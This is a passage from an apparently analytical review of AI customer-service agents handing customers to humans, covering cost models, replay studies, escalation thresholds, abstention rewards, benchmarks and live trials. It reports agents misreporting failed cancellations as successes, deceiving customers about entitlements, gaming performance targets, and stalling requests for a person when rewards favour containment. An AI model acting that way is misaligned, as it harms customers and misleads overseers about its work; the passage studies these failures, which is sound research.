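One objection to a binding rule is that some customers ask for a person out of habit, before describing their problem. If the agent has a 95% chance of solving it, answering is worth $28.50 and handing off $22.50, so each of these requests costs the company and its customers $6. Other customers want something that nobody can give them. In one example from *XYEval* (2026), which tests whether agents resist users' bad ideas, a passenger demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place. The agent knows the rules forbid a refund, but it transfers him when he insists on a supervisor. The paper describes this as surrendering to an aggressive user with an unhelpful transfer.

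The model partly supports the objection. If neither the agent nor the human can resolve the problem, q and s are both zero and the critical price is $5.50. Stalling then pays at the true handoff cost, even with no scoring fault. But it gains only 20 cents per request, while stalling a customer whom a human could have helped loses $10.25. Stalling therefore pays on average only if the agent is right more than 98% of the time when it judges that a human can't help. That judgment could be wrong because a supervisor may be able to make exceptions that the agent's instructions don't mention.

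A customer's request for a person is also evidence about whether the agent can solve the problem. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites call-centre research in which speech recognition failures increased customers' demand for human service. In such cases the customer has noticed a fault that the agent may have missed. Suppose the agent can solve 80% of problems of some kind, and 10% of the customers it could help ask for a person, compared with 40% of those it couldn't. Among the customers who ask, its chance of success is only 50%, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so handing off is the better choice.

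For reflexive requests, a single fair offer recovers much of the loss. If 40% of these customers accept the offer and the agent then succeeds 95% of the time, it resolves 38% of the requests. If the offer takes 90 seconds, or $0.25 of the customer's time, the average gain over an immediate handoff is $2.60 per request. The company could also place the customer in the queue first and let the agent offer help while she waits. She keeps her place unless she says her problem is solved, so the attempt delays nobody. The agent has no reason to talk her out of the queue as long as the reward counts only real resolutions.

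## Tests on recorded calls and chats

Whether a handoff is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails, how early the failure shows, and how long customers will wait for a person. Companies' logs hold some of this information, and researchers used them long before language models could answer customers. In the usual method, called *replay*, a program receives a recorded conversation up to some point and decides whether to transfer the customer then. The researchers compare its decision with what happened later. Replay takes few resources and puts no customer at risk, but a log records only the outcome of the choice that was made at the time.

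### Predicting failed calls at AT&T

AT&T tested a telephone system called How May I Help You on live calls to one of its customer care centres. Callers said what they wanted in their own words. The system tried to match each request to one of 14 tasks, such as charging a call to a calling card, and other requests had to go to an operator. Because the system was experimental, a human agent monitored every call and could take over.

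*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002) used 4,692 of these calls to train and test a program that predicts failure. It counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the human agent took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. About a third of the calls were problematic, so a program that always predicted success would be right 67.1% of the time.

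Each call had 53 features, a few of which came from human labelling and served only for comparison. The automatic features included the speech recogniser's transcript, the system's confidence in each possible task, and how often it had repeated a question. A learning program called RIPPER produced if-then rules from the features. One rule predicts trouble when the caller's second utterance is long and the system has classified it, probably wrongly, as a request to dial a number.

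Almost all the calls lasted five exchanges or fewer, so a useful warning had to come early.

| What the program has seen | Accuracy | Problematic calls caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts success) | 67.1% | 0% | none given |
| One exchange | 69.6% | 31.6% | 56.6% |
| Two exchanges | 79.2% | 49.5% | 79.7% |

A smaller set of features that didn't depend on AT&T's tasks was slightly more accurate after two exchanges, at 80.3%. Adding human labels for whether the system had understood each utterance raised accuracy to 85.7%. Much of the remaining error therefore came from misunderstandings that the system hadn't detected.

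The program caught 64% of the hang-ups and 59% of the takeovers in the test calls, but only 31% of the calls in which the system did the wrong task. In one wrong-task call, the caller asked how much a bill was. The system treated this as a request to charge a call to another number, collected the digits and said thank you, with no indication that it was doing the wrong task. Walker and colleagues then trained a second version on equal numbers of successes and wrong tasks. It caught 79% of the wrong tasks but also wrongly flagged 39% of the successes.

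Walker and colleagues name two costs for a company to weigh. A needless transfer wastes an operator's time, and a missed one may lose an irritated customer. They count the two errors equally in their results, which amounts to transferring a caller whenever the chance of success is below 50%. At the refund example's prices of $22.50 for a missed transfer and $7.50 for a needless one, the program's 143 missed and 34 needless transfers on 867 test calls would cost about $4.00 per call. Transferring every caller would cost $5.03 per call, and transferring none would cost $7.40. They point out that RIPPER could have learned from unequal costs if the costs had been known.

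### Adding the queue at Microsoft

The AT&T program did not consider whether an operator was free. Paek and Horvitz (2004) accounted for operator availability with a queueing model of call volume and service time, and worked out how their procedure would have performed on logged calls to an existing system. *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) describes a version that reads the current wait directly from the queue.

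The data came from VoiceDialer, which answered internal directory calls at Microsoft and tried to recognise one of more than 20,000 names. The logs covered about 60,000 sessions over a year. VoiceDialer connected 45% of callers to the right person. Another 25% pressed a key for an operator, and 13% hung up. The system transferred the rest itself because it couldn't find the name or had made too many mistakes. Its fixed policy allowed at most four steps.

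The failure model was a set of Bayesian networks, which are probability models of how variables influence one another. At each of the four steps, one network predicted how the call would end, and others predicted how long it would last for each possible ending. Their inputs included the spread of the recogniser's confidence scores and whether the same name kept coming up. With hang-ups excluded, the networks predicted the ending correctly 90% of the time at the first step and 75 to 82% of the time at the later ones. That was 13 to 23 percentage points better than always guessing the most common ending.

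For the transfer rule, Horvitz and Paek measured cost purely in callers' time. Let a be the chance that the system completes the call by itself, T the expected time still to spend with the system, and W the time needed to reach an operator and get an answer. Transferring now takes W. Continuing takes T + (1 − a)W on average, because the callers whom the system fails still have to wait. The rule therefore transfers the caller when

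a < T/W.

If the system needs another 24 seconds on average, the deferral threshold is 0.60 for a 40-second wait and 0.20 for a two-minute wait. With no wait, the rule transfers everybody, because this calculation doesn't count the operator's time.

Horvitz and Paek replayed held-out calls at assumed waits from zero to 120 seconds. Of the callers who had pressed a key for an operator, the rule would have transferred 100% sooner at a wait of zero, and this share fell along an S-shaped curve as the wait grew. Among everyone who had ended up with an operator, more than 2,000 sessions, the share fell more slowly and the average time saved was larger, though more variable. At waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, calls were shorter on average and less variable in length under the rule than under the old policy.

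The first two comparisons make the rule look better than it is, because they include only callers who needed an operator in the end. They miss the callers whom the rule would have transferred out of calls that were about to succeed. The replay also assumes that operators are always right, that nobody hangs up, and that an extra transfer doesn't lengthen the queue. Saketos and colleagues later dropped the last assumption by using a queue-dependent threshold. The rule also compares an immediate transfer only with continuing under the old policy, not with listening to one more answer first.

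Horvitz and Paek knew that time was a crude measure, and proposed a fuller one in dollars. It includes the cost of running the system, a fee for each call an operator handles, a cost for each lost caller, and separate prices for time spent with the machine and time spent in the queue. They suggested asking callers what they would pay to avoid recognition errors. They hadn't measured any of these amounts, or built the model the formula needs of when callers give up in the queue. But because the formula counts lost callers as a cost, a system following it would gain nothing by driving callers away, as long as the company set that cost high enough.

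### Marking the moment in Chinese shopping chats

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, turned the question into a labelling task called machine-human chatting handoff. They collected 3,500 chats about clothing and 4,000 about make-up from Taobao, a large Chinese shopping platform. Each message has a label, "normal" or "transferable", and a model has to predict the label from that message and the earlier ones. Their model checks for rare words, long messages and negative emotion. It also compares each message with earlier ones, because a customer who repeats a question has usually not had an answer.

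Standard accuracy measures treat a transfer one message early as a complete miss. *Time to Transfer* introduces a more forgiving score, Golden Transfer within Tolerance. A predicted transfer that is Δ messages away from a labelled one scores

exp(−Δ² / 2T²),

where the tolerance T is 1, 2 or 3. One message early scores 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95. A further setting, λ, makes the score lopsided by multiplying T² by 1 + λ for early transfers and by 1 − λ for late ones. With T = 1 and λ = 0.5, one message early scores 0.72 and one message late scores 0.37. A positive λ suits a company that cares more about its customers' experience than about staff time, so λ does some of the work of a handoff price, although nobody derived it from costs.

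The score averages over the transfers that the model predicts, so the model loses no marks for skipping labelled ones. If the labels mark messages 4, 8 and 12, and the model transfers only at message 12, it gets full marks even though the customer went through eight more messages than necessary.

In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the transfer labels and the customer's final rating. They used 13,540 longer Taobao chats, labelled by two annotators with linguistic training. Their agreement was 0.85 on one set and 0.88 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chats with later transfer labels tended to have lower ratings. This doesn't show that late handoffs cause dissatisfaction, because negative emotion was one of the reasons for labelling a message transferable, and a customer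 who is angry near the end will probably leave a low rating anyway. Finding out whether late handoffs lower ratings takes a live experiment like the one in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, added two parts to these models. One estimates the customer's state from the emotion in the messages so far and adjusts the prediction. The other simulates labour cost by counting one unit for each message the model would transfer, and adds the total to the training loss with a small weight. On the longer clothing chats, F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 66.7 for the 2020 model, 67.1 for the 2021 model and 67.9 with both additions. The tolerant score at T = 1 rose more, from 74.2 to 75.8 and then 79.6. Either part alone produced most of the last rise, with scores of 79.8 for the customer-state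 part and 78.6 for the simulator, and using both did no better than the customer-state part alone.

Zhong and colleagues measure labour cost by "invalid cost", the share of the model's errors that are needless transfers. They report that it fell from 59.0% to 53.4% on the shorter clothing chats and from 56.6% to 54.2% on the make-up chats. This share can fall without saving any labour if the model misses more customers who need a person. F1 on the clothing chats barely moved, so the total number of errors may have stayed the same. If it did, the simulator replaced 5.6 needless transfers with 5.6 missed ones for every 100 errors. At the refund example's prices, this saves $42 and loses $126.

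Heavier weights on the simulator eventually made both cost and accuracy worse. One possible reason is a minus sign in the published formula that would reward predicted labour cost instead of penalising it, although this could be a misprint. Zhong and colleagues themselves doubt that the simulator, which includes no wages, minutes or queue, reflects true labour cost.

### Language models as judges and agents

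Later work uses language models for much of the labelling and separates judgements that the older studies combined. Walker and colleagues counted every takeover as a failure. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) has a judge read the agent's instructions, the conversation and the tool log, then choose among outcomes that include success, failure and "appropriately transferred". The check in *SCOPE* also separates whether a handoff was warranted from whether one took place.

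The agents have also changed. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. It runs on commercial language models, with the bank's policies in its instructions and no further training. When a second program detects a reason to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, it directs the customer to another channel, for instance a specialist team's phone line.

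Atreya and colleagues report that this program's precision and recall both exceeded 90% in all the main handoff scenarios. Precision is the share of its handoffs that were right, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that it made. The researchers measured both on a prepared set of trigger phrases and test prompts, not on live chats. The results are good evidence that the program recognises situations the bank thought to write down, but little evidence of how it would handle a distressed customer who uses none of the expected words.

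High precision on a prepared test set can also drop in service, where few messages call for a handoff. Suppose half the test prompts needed one, and precision and recall were both 90%. The program would then hand off 10% of the prompts that didn't need it. In the 2021 clothing chats, only 6.6% of messages were transferable. With the same error rates on those chats, precision would be about 39%, so most handoffs would be unnecessary.

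The researchers separately tested how well the agent sorted cases. The bank had no labelled chats, so they built simulated customers, or "digital twins", from phone transcripts and case records. On about 3,000 simulated cases, the best model improved classification accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's older phone menu. When the bank's specialists played the customer, the improvement was 16.0%. Neither figure measures whether the agent hands off at the right time.

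### What replay cannot show

When a worker took over an AT&T call, the recording could not show whether the system would have recovered. Walker and colleagues counted all these calls as failures but admitted that the label was noisy, because one worker might step in at the first error while another let the system recover. In the test calls, 142 of the program's 176 warnings were right by this count, or 81%. But 61 of those 142 warnings were for calls that a worker took over. If the system would have recovered in half of those calls, only 63% of the warnings were right. Hang-ups are just as ambiguous, since a caller may hang up out of frustration with the system or because a child is crying.

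A larger gap is that the records don't show what result a human would have achieved in each chat the agent kept. Replay requires assumptions about that result and about whether the customer would have waited for a human.

For some decisions, replay doesn't have this gap. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) studies recorded calls in which a European telecoms company offered its mobile customers an electricity contract. It trains one program to predict which calls will fail and another to decide when to give up, because a risk estimate alone doesn't determine when to act on it. The result of giving up early is known, because there would be no sale and the log shows how much time the rest of the call took. A handoff, however, starts a new conversation with somebody else, which the log records only if it took place.

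Labels also reflect the habits of whoever made them. High agreement between annotators means that they applied the same guidelines in the same way, but the guidelines could still be wrong for a company with a long queue. Logs of real transfers can be worse. In the earlier example with five kinds of request, a company working to its 80% containment target would log handoffs only for requests that the agent solves 20% of the time. A model trained to reproduce those logs would keep the requests that the agent solves half the time, although handing each of them off would gain $7.50. This model would score perfectly on replay, but the surcharge would remain in the new system even if the company had dropped the target.

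Montreuil and colleagues' reweighting would help little with logs like VoiceDialer's. The automatic transfers followed a fixed rule, so no similar calls were handled differently by chance, and callers who pressed a key for an operator had their own reasons, which the log may not record. Random handoffs would supply the missing cases, but they have to be made during live calls.

Logs also go out of date. VoiceDialer became worse at recognising names as employees left and new ones arrived, until someone retuned it. Changing the agent has a more immediate effect, because every customer message in a log is a reply to something the old agent wrote. Once the new agent words its answer differently, the customer's next recorded message no longer fits.

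Simulated customers avoid this problem because they can answer whatever the agent writes. Atreya and colleagues found that their digital twins wrote much like the real callers. But a digital twin has lost no money and has no other demands on its time, so when it gives up waiting depends on its instructions and the model behind it.

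## Laboratory experiments with language models

Researchers in a laboratory can set the handoff price themselves, whereas a company's log shows what happened at one price. The researchers can state the price in a model's instructions or build it into the training reward, then count how often the model asks for help. Most of these experiments use quiz questions, programming tasks or simulated customers.

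### The price a model starts with

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models choose between acting on their own prediction and escalating to a human. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. None of the five tasks involved customer support.

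Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that a lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made its prediction. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. Because the hint gave the model a known accuracy, the researchers could measure how escalation changed as accuracy rose. They fitted a straight line to the results and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation the model's *implicit threshold*.

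The recorded human decision counts as the right answer, so the human in this set-up is never wrong. A threshold of 80% then means the model treats an escalation as 20% as bad as an error. The last column converts each threshold into a handoff price, assuming an error costs $30, as in the refund example.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied handoff price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $14.10 |
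| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $13.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $5.70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $4.50 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $2.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $2.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | below $0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | below $0 |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced one GPT-5 model with the other could therefore change its handoff price about fivefold without changing the instructions. The figures are rough because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

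The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case (66%). Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment. Because the estimates are inferred from escalation rates, any noise in those rates affects them.

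### Stating the price

Nobody had told the models what an escalation cost, so none of the thresholds in the table was wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They counted how often each model made the right choice at that threshold, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

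| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Price stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Price stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The stated price barely affected Qwen until the model could reason about it. Reasoning without a stated price didn't help Qwen either, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. GPT-5-mini responded to the price even at its lowest reasoning setting. The reasoning tests used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, but the gains from combining reasoning with a stated price are too large for the smaller sample to explain. A more serious limit is that the researchers stated only one price in these tests, so we don't know whether either model would move its threshold by the right amount if the price doubled.

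Training on worked examples did better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The examples covered six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the training examples did not include.

Without a hint about its accuracy, the model scored about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks, and even that overstates its ability. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the same calculation. Any accuracy in that range leads it to implement the prediction at a cost ratio of 2 and to escalate at a ratio of 8 or more. These blanket decisions are mostly right because the details of the case seldom matter at those ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the details do matter, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.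 A support agent would also have to work without the hint. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply a given cost ratio, but this training didn't teach it to estimate its own chance of success.

### A charge for each human step

Putting the price in the reward avoids asking the model for an estimate. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, did this with a method called ReHAC. They trained a Llama-2 model to decide, at each step of a task, whether ChatGPT or a human should take the next step. Its reward was

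T − λC,

where T is the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, and C is the number of steps the human takes. They tried charges λ of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If a perfect answer were worth $30, the middle charge would be $2.40 per human step.

Fourteen graduate students supplied the human steps for training. Each step had a 50% chance of going to a student, regardless of difficulty. Unlike most support logs, the data therefore include human results on steps that ChatGPT could have handled alone.

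Feng and colleagues found that, on questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, a higher penalty for human steps led to fewer of them and worse answers. They also compared the trained policy with ChatGPT given a simple instruction to decide when to involve a human. The trained policy used about 30% more human steps at a penalty of 0.06 and about 20% fewer at 0.10, and earned a higher reward in both cases.

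Further tests used GPT-4 in place of the human, with a charge of 0.08. The scores below are out of 100, before the charge is subtracted.

| Task | ChatGPT alone | GPT-4 alone | Trained mix | Steps GPT-4 took in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 22.4 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 51.5% |
| Questions needing implicit reasoning | 60.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 20.5% |
| Database queries | 53.0 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 4.2% |

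In the ReHAC experiments, the same charge produced help rates from 4% to 51% across tasks, so a developer who wanted a particular rate would have to find a different charge for each task. Each test set had only 100 questions, so the trained policy's 2.7-point lead over the simple instruction on database queries amounts to fewer than three questions. Unlike in a customer-support handoff, the human takes one step and passes the task back, and nobody waits in a queue.

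### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Since 2025, many researchers have trained models to abstain from answering factual questions they are likely to get wrong. Abstaining resembles a handoff, except that nobody takes over. The usual reward is *ternary*, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares the ternary reward with a binary reward that gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. Under GRPO, the binary reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while the ternary reward preserved it. This is good evidence for the earlier prediction about the obvious reward, which scores a handoff the same as a failure. An agent trained on that reward would probably stop handing off, even if it did so often at the start.

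The size of the penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining, and reports that this directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers across several models and datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a set-up closer to a handoff, in which the model can stop partway through its reasoning and trigger a fallback, such as deferring to someone else. The model then earns a fixed reward that represents the fallback's value.

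*TIAR* (2026) criticises the ternary reward for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. That criticism seems misplaced for a support agent, because the threshold should depend on what errors and handoffs cost, and a hard question already lowers the agent's chance of success. The paper instead bases the abstention reward on the loss avoided minus the gain forgone. With the usual scores, this is 1 − 2p for a question the model gets right with probability p. Answering is worth 2p − 1, so the two are still equal at p = 50%. The new reward widens the gap between the better and worse choices but doesn't move the threshold.

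*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also sets a separate abstention reward for each question. It first trains a model that can't abstain, estimates how often that model gets each question right, and gives a higher reward for abstaining on the harder questions. In the simplest case, if the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.8. If further training raised that rate to 60%, abstaining would still bring a higher reward than answering. The method therefore corrects the reward during training when the model abstains too often or too rarely, much as a training program adjusts a surcharge to meet a containment target.

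A reward that makes abstention attractive can also stop a weak model from improving, which *KARL* (2026) calls the "abstention trap". Suppose GRPO samples seven answers and one abstention under the ternary reward. The abstention scores above the group average unless at least four of the seven answers are right. A model that is right 5% of the time will almost never manage that, so it abstains more and more. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all score 0 and training stops changing the model. The refund example's reward would favor abstention even more, because a handoff there beats the average unless at least six of the seven answers work. An agent that solves few problems at the start might learn to hand over every customer, which is the right policy for its present ability but gives it no practice at solving problems. Training the agent to solve problems first, and setting the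 handoff's reward afterwards, should reduce the risk.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues from theory that we should expect such failures when a reward penalises errors and the model can choose to abstain. Its proposed fix is close to a method that rewards correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. For a support agent, this would mean applying a confidence threshold for handing off once the agent is deployed, instead of putting a price on handoffs in the reward.

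### Deciding partway through an answer

An agent may get better evidence of its chance of success after it starts work. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) has a small model update an estimate of its eventual success as it writes, and pass the task to a larger model if the estimate falls below a threshold. Shaikh calls this Bayesian self-escalation. When the answer is complete, the best threshold is the familiar q − c/V. Before then, waiting may be worthwhile because the next few words bring more evidence.

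In a simulation, a smaller model could hand tasks off to a larger one that was right 90% of the time. A handoff was penalized 0.15 times as much as an error, so at the last step it was best to hand off when the smaller model's chance of being right was below 0.75. Before that, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08, because each extra step took little computing and was informative. This policy handed off 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. A simpler rule, which compared handing off now with finishing the answer and ignored the option to hand off later, handed off 68% of tasks, got 93.4% right and used more computing. The simulated evidence followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real models.

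Shaikh also made some failures look like successes, so that the small model was confidently wrong. With 30% of failures altered this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handoff rate fell from 47% to 37%. A company that watched only its containment rate would think the agent had improved.

His test with real models used 257 short programming tasks and two Qwen models. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed off 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Deciding whether to hand off only after each answer was complete took about 40% more computing for similar accuracy. This was one run with one pair of models, and it used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the policy that did best in the simulation.

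In the same test, the large model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those that the small model had failed. If human workers also struggle with the cases the agent fails, a threshold that uses their overall success rate as q will make the agent hand off too many cases.

### How support benchmarks score a transfer

The experiments so far had no customers, but the τ-bench family of benchmarks simulates them. Yao and colleagues score only the final database and the information given to the customer, so an agent that transfers the customer to a human gets the same score as if it had stopped at that point.

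*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, because those tasks required leaving the database unchanged. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would also leave the database unchanged, so it should score about the same. A weak agent that passed fewer than 38% of the airline tasks could therefore raise its score by transferring every customer. These rates reflect how many requests the benchmark's designers wanted the agent to refuse, not how well a human would handle them.

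Some developers now train agents on τ-bench tasks. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) does this and adds rewards for individual turns, such as 0.3 for looking up a record. In conversations that ended in failure, the penalty for the outcome could outweigh these small rewards, so training could discourage a useful look-up. A small bonus for a sensible transfer to a human might be outweighed in the same way, because the benchmark would still score most of those conversations as failures.

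A later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), instructs agents to transfer a customer only when they cannot handle the request themselves. Its simulated customers also make mistakes. In one conversation, the agent offered a transfer, the customer accepted, and the simulator ended the chat before the agent could use the transfer tool. All eight errors that the reviewers marked in the telecom tasks were of this kind, though such an error affects the score only if the task required a transfer. In another case, the simulator was instructed to ask for a human if an outbound flight was unavailable, but it booked the return flight instead.

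Few papers report how often agents transfer customers to a human needlessly or fail to transfer them when they should. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives the simulated customers emotions, counts needless transfers as one of its fifteen types of fault, but finds that most failures come from carrying out the task badly. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), only one of GPT-5-mini's 11 failures in a small telecom trial was a premature transfer.

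*PersonaChatBench* (2026) varies the simulated customer's manner while keeping the problem the same, and transfer rates differed widely between types of customer. Where a handoff was possible, agents handed off 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer, 11.7% with customers who asked several questions at once, 21.1% with customers who worried about risk, and 31.2% (179 of 574) with one type of customer who kept talking after the agent had given a decision. The benchmark graded 152 of those 179 handoffs as wrong endings. In one case that the agent should have settled from its records, 17 of 20 models passed the customer to a manager.

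The agents in these tests seem to treat a customer's persistence as a reason to hand off, even though it is weak evidence of whether the agent can solve the problem. A single handoff rate for a model can therefore mislead, because a more talkative set of customers would raise it. If training with a large penalty for handoffs removed these needless transfers, it might also teach the agent to ignore persistent customers who do need a person, but the benchmark's results are not enough to tell whether it would.

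### Experiments on obstruction

A search of AI research papers found no experiment that trains or instructs a support agent to keep customers from reaching a person and then counts how many requests for a person it ignores. The earlier calculations of when stalling earns more reward therefore have no direct laboratory test. Such a test would need little beyond existing benchmarks. Researchers could program simulated customers to ask for a person, train agents with several different handoff penalties, and count the messages between the request and the transfer. They could then repeat the training but score abandoned conversations as resolved, which should make stalling worthwhile at a much lower penalty.

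Some experiments put agents under commercial pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines support agents that serve a customer with a known entitlement, such as a refund to her card. A second language model reads the transcript and records whether the agent told her about the refund, promoted store credit instead, or made a false claim. Researchers could easily adapt this method to handoffs by making access to a person the entitlement.

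*EAIR* (2026) simulates a support desk of six agents, each with its own performance target. Under strong pressure, the agents get a warning in their instructions, a live dashboard and messages from a manager. The manager sent 139 warnings under strong pressure and none under mild pressure. The simulated customer's satisfaction depends on the compensation she receives, and the researchers look for agents that game their targets. Replacing those targets with a containment target would come close to the missing experiment, but the three kinds of pressure would have to be tested separately to find out which one mattered.

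*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests obstruction from the customer's side. Language models act as personal assistants that try to cancel a subscription while the company's scripted process puts offers and surveys in their way. When the user had ruled out offers in advance, none of 1,343 attempts across 17 models ended with the assistant accepting an offer or a pause. Without that instruction, 168 of 1,343 attempts did, and three small models accounted for nearly all of them. The assistant failed to cancel in 440 obstructed attempts, and in 184 of those it told the user it had succeeded. These users would find out from their next bill that they were still subscribed, while a company that saw only its own records would count them as willing customers.

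### Customers who don't tire

Simulated customers follow scripts. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the script determines whether a caller may accept a transfer to a person. Some callers must politely refuse every offer. The others accept, and the call ends as soon as the agent says it is connecting them. No caller waits in a queue, explains the problem again, or hangs up before a worker answers, so a transfer has no downside for the simulated caller.

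Experiments with language models can make late handoffs look better than they are. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies conversations that start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one. On a coding task, the cheap model alone scored 85.0. An early switch raised the score to 96.0 at a cost of 5.2 cents, and a late switch raised it to 94.0 for 2.4 cents. Late switches noticeably reduced quality only in tasks where the cheap model had already built part of the final product. On these figures, a developer would usually let the cheap model try for longer. But the experiment had no human agent who might mind taking over late, and no customer who might get frustrated before the handoff, as some of Alibaba's customers did in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

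Researchers could write impatience into the scripts, but they would also have to measure its effects. When Atreya and colleagues compared automated and human ratings of their bank's agent, the two agreed 76 to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. Automated ratings could therefore miss much of the harm that stalling does.

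Customer departures are even harder to simulate. Whether stalling raises the agent's reward depends heavily on the share of customers who leave when it stalls. The researcher who writes the script chooses that share, and so determines much of the result. The script also ends with the conversation, so the score doesn't count a customer who gives up and phones two days later.

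## Live trials in customer service

In live trials, real customers decide how long they will put up with an agent, so researchers don't have to assume a limit. Researchers at T-Tech and Alibaba have published three trials of agents that passed some of their work to people.

### A reward that rarely pays for a handoff

T-Tech pays customers a bonus for referring friends, and they write to support when a bonus is late or a friend's application has gone missing. An older bot recognised 29 kinds of request and followed scripts. Stoianov and colleagues replaced it with their agent, which can read a customer's account but can't change it.

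They couldn't simply train the model to copy human operators. They checked 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies, and only 74.8% had full support in the sources open to the agent. Often the missing evidence was in a customer record. An agent that copied such replies would learn to state facts it has no way of knowing, so the GRPO reward uses them only as a partial guide. A text answer earns

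F × (0.3 + 0.7G),

where F, from 0 to 1, is how well the evidence that the agent looked up supports its facts. G is how much the answer covers of the operator's verifiable claims. There is also a bonus of up to 0.2 for retrieving the right rules, and there are penalties for breaking rules, missing the customer's need or running on too long.

A handoff contains no facts to check, so a separate rule scores it. It can earn credit in two situations:

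- The customer's latest message matches a keyword pattern for requests for a human operator.
- The case needs nothing from the knowledge base, and none of the eight responses sampled for it looks up the customer's records.

An ineligible handoff earns zero. An eligible handoff earns less if another sampled response is a text answer with a higher score. Stoianov and colleagues don't state how large the credit is, and it doesn't depend on whether an operator would solve the problem.

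The second situation is probably uncommon. It can't occur in the half of training conversations that need the knowledge base. In the other half, if even one of the eight responses opens the customer's records, handoffs in all eight lose the credit. Most of the credit for handoffs in training therefore probably depended on the keywords.

The agent's instructions call for a handoff in more cases than its reward credits. Under the instructions, the agent should hand over when the customer asks for an operator, when the request needs an action that the agent can't perform, or when the customer rejects its explanation. Suppose a customer wants her bonus in a different account, which the agent can't arrange. It should hand her over, but her message contains no keyword, so the handoff will usually earn zero. If the reward's check detects that the agent can't fulfil the request, it sets G to at least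 0.5. By the published formula, an honest refusal whose facts are all correct then earns 0.65, or 0.59 if a judge decides that it misses her need entirely. GRPO would therefore train the agent to explain why it can't fulfil the request instead of passing her to a human who can.

### Requests that the keywords miss

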